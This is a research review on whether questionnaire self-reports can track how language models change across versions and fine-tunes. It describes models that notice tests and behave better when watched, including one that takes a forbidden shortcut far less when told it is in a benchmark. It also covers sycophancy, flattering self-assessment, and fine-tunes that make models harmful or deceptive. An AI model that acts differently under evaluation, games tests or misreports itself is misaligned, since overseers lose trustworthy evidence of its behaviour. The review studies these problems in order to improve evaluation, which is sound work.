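Models have since become much better at noticing tests. In one of the tests behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI was testing behaviour, but a questionnaire with fifty statements to rate from 1 to 5 is surely easier to recognise as a test than a simulated task.

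How often a model recognizes that it is being tested changes from version to version, which is a problem for a regression test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as US models. In its safety audits, Anthropic measures how often a model's awareness of a test affects a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the shares as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, and criticizes Anthropic for not saying in which direction the choices changed.

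A small experiment shows how this can distort a comparison. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with an incentive to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Version | Took the shortcut, no line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
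|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Fall between versions | 23 points | 46 points |

The improvement looks twice as large when the prompt makes clear that it is a test. Both versions received the same wording, so keeping the prompt fixed would not have prevented this. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. A trait questionnaire in effect names its objective,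 because a statement such as "Insult people" makes it obvious which answer looks good.

### Balanced statements

The simplest way to correct for a changing offset is balanced keying. In Meyer and colleagues' formulas, where F and R are the averages for the forward- and reverse-keyed items, the trait score changes by (ΔF − ΔR) / 2 and the bias by (ΔF + ΔR) / 2. If F rises by 0.3 and R falls by 0.1, the trait score rises by 0.2 and the bias by 0.1.

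Meyer and colleagues report that among people, the averages for forward- and reverse-keyed statements correlate at −0.69 to −0.82, because someone who endorses one kind tends to reject the other. Among the 56 models, the correlation was +0.61 to +0.81. If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, which gives the 81% for agreeableness.

Each model's bias was stable in direction and size within a questionnaire, which gives some support to defenders of these tests. But some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a developer can't assume that further training will always push the bias the same way. Model size predicted the bias only weakly.

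Meyer and colleagues also suggest balancing a questionnaire by reversing the answer scale on half of the statements, which is easier than rewriting them, but they have not tested this. It could add a new source of error, because Jung and colleagues found that reversing the answer options made models much less consistent. Neither reversing the scale nor rewriting the statements corrects for flattery.

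### Fixed characters

Political scientists developed anchoring vignettes to compare people who use a scale differently. In one survey, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did. The researchers also had everyone rate the same invented citizens, described in the vignettes, and the Chinese respondents rated them higher too. After the researchers corrected for this difference, Mexico ranked above China.

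A developer can, for example, have each of two checkpoints rate its own agreeableness and that of two fixed characters, one grudging and one warm.

| Who the model rates | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grudging character | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Warm character | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Itself | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The characters have not changed, so any change in their ratings comes from how the model uses the scale. The distance between them has shrunk from 2.0 points to 1.8. The later checkpoint rates itself 1.4 points above the grudging character, which equals 1.4 × 2.0 / 1.8, or 1.56 points, on the earlier scale. Its corrected score is therefore 3.56. The raw score rose by 0.1, but on the earlier scale agreeableness fell by 0.24.

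Two characters are enough to correct both the offset and the slope, so this remedy, unlike balanced statements, can handle a model that starts using more extreme answers. It assumes that both checkpoints understand the characters in the same way. If training has made the model a stricter judge of people in general, the grudging character's rating falls for a reason unrelated to how the model uses the scale.

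The method also assumes that the model rates itself by the same standard it applies to others. A model that rates itself too favorably breaks this assumption, because it is unlikely to favor invented characters in the same way. A model that has learned to say it has no feelings also breaks it, because it would not say this of the characters, who are human.

The correction also adds noise, because subtracting one character's change from the model's own involves four scores instead of two. With averages of 20 runs and the earlier figure of 0.3 for variation between runs, the threshold for a reliable change rises from 0.19 to about 0.26.

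### An AI assistant in general

A developer can also have the model rate "an AI assistant in general" on the same statements and track the gap between that score and the model's score for itself. This can help where the invented characters fail. Suppose training teaches a model that AI systems have no feelings, and its agreeableness score for itself falls from 3.8 to 3.2 while its score for AI assistants falls from 3.6 to 3.0. The gap stays at 0.2, so the developer can attribute the fall to a change in the model's view of AI.

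Flattery of all AI assistants cancels in the same way, but flattery of only the model itself remains in the gap, as does the effect of training text that describes this particular model's character.

The gap can also hide the change the developer is looking for. If fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model behave ruthlessly and also describe every AI assistant as ruthless, both scores fall together and the gap again stays at 0.2. The scores would look just like those of the model that learned to deny having feelings, so the developer would have to look at how the two models behave with users to tell them apart.

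## What comparisons between models, settings and releases show about change

Researchers have often compared questionnaire scores with behaviour, but mostly across different models or across settings of one model. A developer who wants a regression test needs to know whether a model's score changes when training changes its behaviour.

### Two correlations that can disagree

Suppose three models each pass through three checkpoints. At each one, a researcher records the model's agreeableness score and the share of its conversations that human raters judge kind.

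| Model | Score at each checkpoint | Kind conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 62%, 60%, 58% |
| B | 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 72%, 70%, 68% |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 82%, 80%, 78% |

The three models' average scores correlate at +1 with their average kindness. Within each model the correlation is −1, because kindness falls by two points whenever the score rises by 0.1. Pooling all nine checkpoints gives a correlation of +0.92. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation would mistake each drop in model A's kindness for an improvement.

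Self-ratings could correctly show which models are kinder but move in the wrong direction between versions of the same model. This could happen if larger models are kinder and rate themselves as kinder, while each further round of training makes every model a little more flattering about itself and a little less patient with users. Typing shows the same pattern. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but people make more mistakes when they type faster than they usually do.

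The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that differences between people show how one person changes only if the same statistical process describes everyone and stays the same over time. He called this condition ergodicity, a term from physics, and argued that people rarely meet it because they learn and develop. Models in training are unlikely to meet it either, since training is meant to change them.

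The mismatch can also favour the questionnaire. In the score equation S = a + bθ + e, suppose each model has its own offset a, which never changes and is unrelated to its trait level θ. Leaving out random error, the correlation between score and trait across models is

r = bσ_θ / √(b²σ_θ² + σ_a²)

where σ_θ and σ_a are the standard deviations of the trait and the offset across models. With a slope of 1, a σ_θ of 0.1 and a σ_a of 0.5, r is only 0.20. Yet within each model the offset cancels, and the score follows every change in the trait exactly.

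Defenders of the regression test should therefore expect weak correlations between models, especially since Meyer and colleagues traced most of the differences between models on the Big Five to response bias. Weak correlations are consistent with the defence but don't support it, because a questionnaire with a slope of zero would also produce them.

### Different models side by side

When Big Five scores fail to match behaviour, the questionnaire may be at fault, because items such as "Have a soft heart" were written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested this explanation with 300 new items about chatbot habits, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The answers formed five consistent traits,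 with alphas of at least 0.93.

Each model also replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, which gave 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
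| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately about the models, so there were stable differences that self-reports could have matched. Self-reports matched them only on verbosity, and even that is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). The result for guardedness is more informative because human raters agreed most about that trait. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average.

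With 25 models, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation for any single trait. The average over the five traits is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human raters'. The evidence for that difference is one test with a p-value of 0.04, which the researcher treats as suggestive. If the difference is real, a developer who checks a questionnaire only against an AI judge could find agreement that human raters would not confirm.

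A trait score may also be too general to predict replies to particular prompts. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched questionnaire statements and prompts much more closely. They turned each of 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into situations in which a user needs advice. For example, a statement about seeing things from another person's point of view became a set of quarrels in which the model could recommend doing so or not. Three annotators checked every situation, and 2,262 remained.

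The researchers gave these to 25 models, 20 times each, and an AI judge sorted the free-form replies into the two courses of action. Self-reported values predicted the advice poorly. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option.

The models were also very consistent. Even in situations that split ten human annotators evenly, a model gave the same advice in more than 90% of its attempts on average. Training that shifts a tendency slightly will therefore change the advice in only a few situations, so a developer needs many such situations to detect drift.

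### One model under different settings

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, looked for a link between questionnaire scores and behaviour within each model. Twelve instruction-tuned models answered the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire under 27 conditions (three system prompts × three temperatures × three repeats). They also did tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy under the same conditions. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

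For each model and task, researchers estimated whether trait scores predicted behaviour across the conditions. About 24% of the links were statistically significant. Of the significant links, only 52% ran in the direction that research on people would suggest, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

Chance alone should make about 5% of the links significant, so some of the significant links may be real. However, answers from one model under 27 similar conditions are hardly independent. A regression test also doesn't need the links to match those found in people. If a model's self-rated neuroticism rises whenever it takes more risks, its developer can use that link. But the developer would have to measure the model's behaviour to find the direction of each link, and the questionnaire was supposed to save that work.

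Several of the same researchers then tested whether the Big Five were too broad. For *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, they wrote questions about attitudes and intentions towards one task, based on a psychological theory of how people plan their actions. A typical item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They compared the answers with behaviour in 11 models, again within each model and across settings.

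| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average in one conversation was +0.25 with the implicit bias task and +0.40 without it, well above the 0.06 to 0.07 for Big Five traits on the same three tasks.

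When a model answers the questionnaire and does the task in the same conversation, it can still see its answers during the task and may act in line with them. A regression test is more like using separate conversations, because the questionnaire never appears in users' conversations. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between answers and behavior across separate conversations. In the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation fell from +0.72 in a shared conversation to −0.14 in separate ones.

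The sycophancy result is the most worrying for a regression test. Moving the questions into a separate conversation left the models' self-reports fairly similar (the two sets correlated at +0.59), but their behaviour in one arrangement was uncorrelated with their behaviour in the other (−0.02). The conversation caused this change, not training, but it shows that questionnaire scores can stay fairly steady while behaviour changes.

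For implicit bias, the link between stated intention and behaviour was strong and remained after the separation, but it was reversed. Under settings where a model expressed a firmer intention to sort words without bias, it sorted them in a more stereotyped way. The reports could be useful to a developer who knew this, but would mislead one who assumed that a better intention meant better behaviour.

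Assigning a character changes a model much more than adjusting the temperature or making small changes to the system prompt, but it did not strengthen the link between self-reports and behaviour. When Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable character, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply while sycophancy barely changed (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67). In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, assigning 30 characters made self-reports steadier in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. However, none of the nine models that had no link between self-reports and behaviour across conversations gained one.

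This weakens the explanation that the settings were too similar, but it does not show what training would do. A character is an instruction about how to answer, and a model may follow it on a questionnaire but not in a moral dilemma. Training changes the weights that produce the answers to both. Characters do affect some behaviour outside questionnaires, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment with social media posts.

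### A description that would fit any assistant

A model's report about itself may reflect little that is specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 models on nine behavioural evaluations and asked them to predict their own results. One evaluation recorded, for each academic subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. Blandfort and Pawar then checked whether a model could identify the subjects on which it did this more often.

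They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and tried to predict each model from the other models' self-reports.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model's report, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Model's report, with its results on other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model's forecast, from the same results | +0.28 |
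| Model's report, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The same, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' reports about themselves, with the exact questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Models' answers fitted behaviour better when they had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves rather than other models. When models saw the exact test questions, their answers fitted their own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. Larger models were no better at describing themselves specifically.

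In some evaluations, little of the variation was specific to one model, so self-report had little model-specific behaviour to predict. On the capability test, for example, only about 4% of the reliable variation was model-specific, because models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard. In two tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, about 97% was model-specific, but self-report still correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08.

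The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers were more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves that was 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate they predicted for AI agents in general. Some predicted that they would never show the behaviour at all. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never cave on any subject.

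A simple model shows the consequence for drift. Let G be the rate that a model gives for AI assistants in general, f the flattering shift, θ its own true rate, and w the weight that its own behaviour carries in the answer:

S = (1 − w)G + wθ + f

Take f as −15 percentage points, as in the study, and assume a G of 20% and a w of 0.05.

| | True rate θ | General rate G | Self-report S | Gap S − G |
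|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 10% | 20% | 4.5% | −15.5 |
| Behaviour gets worse | 40% | 20% | 6.0% | −14.0 |
| Training text portrays AI as worse | 10% | 30% | 14.0% | −16.0 |

In the second row, the true rate quadruples and the self-report rises by 1.5 points. In the third row, the model behaves exactly as before, but its self-report triples because its training text now contains darker descriptions of AI.

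The last column tests a remedy from the previous section, which is to track the gap between a model's rating of itself and its rating of AI assistants. Subtracting G removes the false alarm in the third row, but the remaining gap is almost entirely flattery. It moves by only 1.5 points when behaviour becomes four times as bad.

Blandfort and Pawar's correlations show that models are bad at ranking situations by how badly they behave in them, which is not a direct measure of w. A model could fail at that ranking and still rate itself worse overall once training had made it worse everywhere, and a regression test uses only the overall rating. The study also asked for rates, not agreement with trait statements. Still, it makes a small w plausible, because a model with much knowledge of its own behaviour should have beaten the general answer somewhere.

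### When two releases are the same model

In the comparisons so far, each model had one fixed set of weights. Companies release new versions every few months, and these releases could show how a model changes, but only if they are versions of the same model.

Builds with nearly the same name can behave differently. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, while a different build with nearly the same name competed on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI judge compare the two builds' replies to the same prompts. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the Arena build scored 0.97 for being more verbose than the public build and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. A researcher who gave the public build a questionnaire and took examples of behaviour from the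 Arena would have been studying two different builds.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared results for ChatGPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's API, from mid-August and early October 2025. The August results had roughly ten times as many negative behaviours, such as sycophancy, as positive ones, and the October results had the reverse. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark run, so differences in procedure might have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed in the same comparison, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is the likelier explanation.

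A model's answers can change even when its version is supposed to stay fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports tests of a dated model with its reasoning switched off. Over seven weeks, under the same identifier, one component of its bias in answering yes-or-no moral questions halved, while another was the same to three decimal places. The researchers could not identify what had changed on the company's servers. They advise anyone who combines data from different dates to first collect part of the old data again and report the difference. For comparison, when they repeated identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart, 97.5–98.8% of the answers matched.

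For a regression test, the most useful criterion is whether the later weights came from the earlier ones through further training. If they did, the two releases are one model that has changed. Its habits of answering carry over unless the training altered them, so the offset may cancel. If the later release was pre-trained anew, the weak correlations between models apply directly, even though the releases came out one after the other.

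Outsiders rarely know whether a new version is a new model or the old one trained further. Unless the company says it only continued training, it is safer to assume that a new version number means a new model. Some cases fall in between, such as when a developer trains a new model on an old one's replies, which can pass on habits without passing on any weights.

### What version tracking has found

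Lin's review cites stable scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo from *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023). Huang and colleagues gave the model the BFI every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024. OpenAI moved the model from its June version to its November version during that time, but none of the five trait scores changed significantly.

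Across 2,500 combinations of instruction, wording, language, answer labels and answer order, the questionnaire's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, about half as large as those among people. This variation is small for a language model but larger than many of the changes a regression test is meant to catch.

The flat questionnaire results also don't show whether behaviour stayed the same, because Huang and colleagues tracked only the questionnaire through the update. Kaplan cites a behavioural comparison from the same year, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But their comparison covers the update that introduced the June version, while Huang and colleagues studied the later update that replaced it.

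The bigger step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 produced a bigger change. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave both models a Big Five test 100 times, and they differed significantly on all five traits. GPT-4 never chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". A model that avoids both ends of a five-point scale can't score above 4 or below 2, regardless of its traits, so some of the difference probably comes from how GPT-4 used the scale. The study has no measure of behaviour that could separate this effect from a change in traits.

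Both results need to be compared with how much a model's answers vary when it has not been updated. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) tested this in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 a set of personality questionnaires twice in December 2022, five days apart, and did the same with six newer models in June 2024. No model was updated between its two sessions. They counted how many of the 21 scales showed at least fair agreement between a model's two sets of answers.

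| Model | Scales with at least fair agreement, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |

Bodroža and colleagues found that GPT-4's two sets of answers agreed less than chance would predict on four of the five Big Five scales. Someone comparing a single session before an update with a single session after it could have mistaken this for a change of character. The statistic exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it measures agreement relative to how much the answers vary from statement to statement. A model that answers 3 to nearly everything can therefore score close to zero after changing only one or two answers. The study did not test behaviour.

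Studies of values and moral choices have covered more releases. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the measured values of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families shifted from one generation to the next and became more tightly clustered. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) had models decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and measured how far their choices were from people's. For GPT-4 versions, the distance was 0.7 to 0.8 through most of 2023, 0.6 for the January 2024 version and 0.8 again in April. Without results from testing the same version twice, it is hard to tell whether the January version was closer to human judgment or whether the measure varies by 0.2 from one test to the next.

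Kaplan's review also lists Naser (2026), who traced moral values across the released versions of 14 models. Kaplan criticizes this group of studies because none reports how small a change it could have detected.

Findeis and colleagues come closest to a record of how models treat users. They collected replies to 500 real prompts from successive releases of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini over about a year, and had an AI judge compare each reply with GPT-4o's on traits such as politeness or complimenting the user. The score for each trait is

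strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one reply over the other, and κ (kappa) is the agreement beyond chance. Suppose the judge picks one reply as more polite on 80% of the prompts, and on 75% of those it picks the newer release's. With chance at 50%, κ is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. The strength is relevance times κ, or 0.4.

ChatGPT's style changed more from release to release than Claude's or Gemini's, while the three families became more alike on some traits, such as complimenting the user. The method uses stored replies, so it can include versions that a company has since withdrawn, such as the Arena build of Llama 4 Maverick. But the researchers gave the models no trait questionnaire, so the study can't show whether self-reports would have detected the same changes.

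Someone could give a questionnaire to whichever of those releases are still available and correlate the changes in score with the changes in judged behaviour, but there are too few releases. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 changes, and the four ChatGPT releases in *Feedback Forensics* give only three. A developer with hundreds of checkpoints would have enough changes, but neighbouring checkpoints differ so little that most of each measured change would be noise.

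## Whether scores and behaviour move together when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning offers a way around this noise, because a researcher can deliberately make a model behave much worse and check whether its questionnaire score worsens too. Both versions come from the same original model, which removes the differences between developers that may have blurred the comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

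### Checking a change against an anchor

Health researchers call a questionnaire responsive if its scores change when the patient's condition does. Suppose a clinic gives people with back trouble a mobility questionnaire before and after physiotherapy, and also times how long they can walk without stopping. Walking time serves as the anchor, an outside measure of how much each patient has changed. If ΔS is a patient's change in score and ΔA the change in walking time, the usual check is

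responsiveness = correlation(ΔS, ΔA)

calculated across patients. A questionnaire can separate ill people from healthy ones and still fail this check. For instance, a question about the worst pain of the past year would pick out people with bad backs, but the answer would hardly move in the month after a successful operation.

For a language model, each fine-tune takes the place of a patient, and a behavioural measure serves as the anchor. The sample should include some fine-tunes that do not change behaviour, to test whether the score stays the same when it should. The behavioural measure also has errors, and a poor one can make a good questionnaire look unresponsive.

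### Making models harmful and then repairing them

The idea that fine-tuning might change how a model describes itself comes largely from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). As Vaugrante and colleagues recount, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, without ever describing the habit, and the models could describe it afterwards. A regression test needs self-description to change in this way when training targets only behaviour.

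Vaugrante and colleagues in effect ran a small responsiveness study. They fine-tuned the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, once on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and once on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then trained the six resulting models further on the same kind of material, with correct answers or secure code. With the three originals, this made 15 models.

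The anchor was a set of 320 prompts that invite insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Each model replied ten times to each prompt. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and the researchers kept only the highest of the ten scores.

For the self-rating, they asked each model in four formats whether it was harmless or harmful. In the first three, the model chose between the two words, placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated statements about itself from 1 to 5. The fourth, indirect format gave the model a rule, for example that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers recorded which language the model used to answer an unrelated question. They averaged the four results. The table shows both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the three model sizes.

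| Models | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then trained on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then trained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, measured and self-rated harm have a rank correlation of 0.79. That figure compares levels, but the published averages for each model also show whether the two change together during fine-tuning. Each of the six fine-tuning lines has one harmful and one corrective step. Over these 12 steps, the changes in the two measures correlate at 0.90, and they moved in the same direction in 11 steps.

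This is the best available evidence for the regression test. Most of the 0.90 correlation, however, comes from the difference between steps that made models worse and steps that were meant to make them better. The correlation is 0.66 among the six harmful steps and 0.60 among the six corrective steps, and with so few points, neither differs significantly from zero. The self-ratings tracked the direction of a model's change, but there is much less evidence that they tracked its size.

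### Self-ratings that recover before behaviour does

The trivia-trained models show where the two measures part. Corrective training undid 80% of the rise in their self-rated harm but only 44% of the rise in their measured harm. The gap came from the smaller models:

| Trivia-trained model | Measured harm before and after correction | Self-rated harm before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
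| Mini | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| Nano | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |

A developer who stopped correcting the nano model once its self-rating looked almost normal would have released a model about four fifths as harmful as at its worst. After correction, the code-trained models rated themselves as more harmful than the trivia-trained ones did (0.23 against 0.14), although they scored lower on measured harm (0.24 against 0.43).

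Part of the gap may come from how the researchers scored harm. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability p, the chance that the worst of ten replies is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^10

Suppose a model's score is the chance that at least one of ten independent replies is harmful. If 50% of its replies are harmful, the score is over 99%, and if 5% are, the score is still 40%. Training could therefore remove nine tenths of a model's harmful replies and lower its score by only about 60%. If the model's self-rating follows its typical reply, the self-rating would rightly fall further than the score.

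How much of the gap this explains depends on how the harm is spread over the prompts. If every prompt is equally risky and every reply is either harmless or severely harmful, the scores of 0.71 and 0.43 correspond to harmful replies about 12% and 5.5% of the time. The corrective training then undid 56% of the rise, still well short of 80%. But if the harmful models misbehaved nearly every time on some prompts and the corrected ones only occasionally, the typical reply could have recovered as fully as the self-rating did. We can't tell which is the case from the published scores, because they reflect only the worst reply to each prompt.

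When a chatbot has millions of users, even rare replies reach somebody, so it makes sense to measure the worst of ten replies. A self-rating that follows the typical reply would be a poor guide to the risk from rare bad ones.

### Large shifts and blunt questions

The shifts in this experiment were also much larger than the drift a regression test has to catch. A fall in agreeableness of 0.2 on a five-point scale equals 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the self-rated harm of the trivia-trained models rose by 0.60, twelve times as much, and even the smallest rise, in the nano model trained on insecure code, was 0.21. Graded fine-tuning, which Kaplan used to test a behavioural instrument, would show how small a shift can get before the self-ratings stop responding.

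The questions were also blunter than trait items. The trivia-trained models looked most harmful when they had to choose between two words and least harmful when they gave a number, which is the kind of answer used in trait questionnaires.

The study's only established questionnaire was the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about six values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Vaugrante and colleagues scored each model's answers from −0.5 to 0.5, where lower scores mean a stronger leaning towards the values that the original models claimed when asked directly. A model that became worse should therefore score higher.

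| Training step | Change in measured harm | Change on the moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | +0.64 | +0.26 |
| Then correct answers | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| Insecure code | +0.32 | −0.12 |
| Then secure code | −0.15 | +0.17 |

Questionnaire scores changed in the same direction as behaviour in the trivia-trained models and in the opposite direction in the code-trained ones. A developer relying on the scores would have concluded that training on insecure code morally improved the model by about half a point on the five-point answer scale, and that the repair made it worse by somewhat more.

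Vaugrante and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to ambiguous statements, but response style could also explain it. The original models' average scores ranged from −0.43 for care to 0.09 for equality and purity. After training on insecure code, all six averages lay between −0.37 and −0.19. A model that had become more likely to agree with any statement would produce similarly flat scores, because the questionnaire's statements are worded in favour of the values.

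The questionnaire's overall average changed by a statistically significant amount at all four steps. These results would have supported the modest claim that something in the model had changed, but at two of the steps the average moved in the wrong direction.

### Training on questionnaire items

A trait score can also rise because the training data taught the model how to answer trait questionnaires. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven base models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on only 36 examples. The average Machiavellianism score on the Short Dark Triad rose from 2.73 to 4.22.

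The researchers made those examples from 36 statements in two other Machiavellianism questionnaires, pairing each with the most Machiavellian answer, in the form "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement". For other models they used questionnaires on narcissism or psychopathy, or all the questionnaires together. They edited some statements so that half of the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree". This makes it unlikely that a habit of agreeing caused the rise, which matters because the Short Dark Triad's Machiavellianism scale has no reverse-keyed statements.

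None of the training statements appears on the Short Dark Triad, and Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models generalised beyond the items they had seen. The models can't have memorised the test items from this training, but they were still trained on similar statements. The rise in scores therefore can't show that the questionnaire would detect ruthlessness that a model had picked up from a different kind of text, such as sales transcripts.

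The researchers also tested behaviour, or something close to it, using moral dilemmas and a deception task. In ten of the dilemmas, both a strict rule against harm and a weighing of consequences count against the harmful act. In the deception task, the models had three chances to gain by deceiving someone. The table averages the results over the base models.

| Questionnaires in the training data | Machiavellianism score | Endorsed the harmful act | Deceptive lies out of 3 |
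|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 22% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 54% | 1.43 |
| All three traits | 3.99 | 44% | 1.44 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 50% | 1.53 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 40% | 1.62 |

All four groups that scored higher than the untrained models on the Machiavellianism scale also endorsed more harm and told more lies, so a developer using the scale to detect harmful changes would have flagged all of them. The scale was less useful for ranking the groups by how badly they behaved. Ranking them by score roughly matches their ranking by harmful acts but exactly reverses their ranking by lies, although the differences in lying between the four groups are small compared with the spread within them.

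The effect also weakened as the tests moved away from questionnaires. The type of fine-tuning accounted for 68% of the variance in Machiavellianism scores, 49% in the dilemmas, 32% in deceptive lies and 5% in a test of honesty that benefits someone else. Even the behavioural tests asked for a single choice between two options in an invented situation. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their models overfitted to the short-answer format of the training data and became worse at following instructions. Nobody tested how the models treated users in ordinary conversations.

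The researchers also trained the model's self-description and found that its choices changed to match. This does not guarantee that the self-description will change when training changes the choices, which is what a developer needs from a regression test. A person who gradually gives less to others, for example, may still think of themselves as generous.

### Asking a model how it has changed

Most people who fine-tune models have no wish to corrupt them. To study this everyday kind of fine-tuning, Yoshida and colleagues took 213 versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that users had shared on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models. An AI judge scored, from 1 to 5, how far each version and its original model complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as weapons, fraud and cyberattacks. The researchers counted a version as riskier in a category if its average score was at least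 0.08 higher than the original's, and safer if it was at least 0.08 lower.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models how their safety had changed in each category. They tested two model families under three conditions, which differed in whether the reporting modules they wanted to compare had been trained on those models or categories.

| Method | Direction named correctly |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, asked directly | 13–32% |
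| Random guessing among three answers | 33% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 44–65% |
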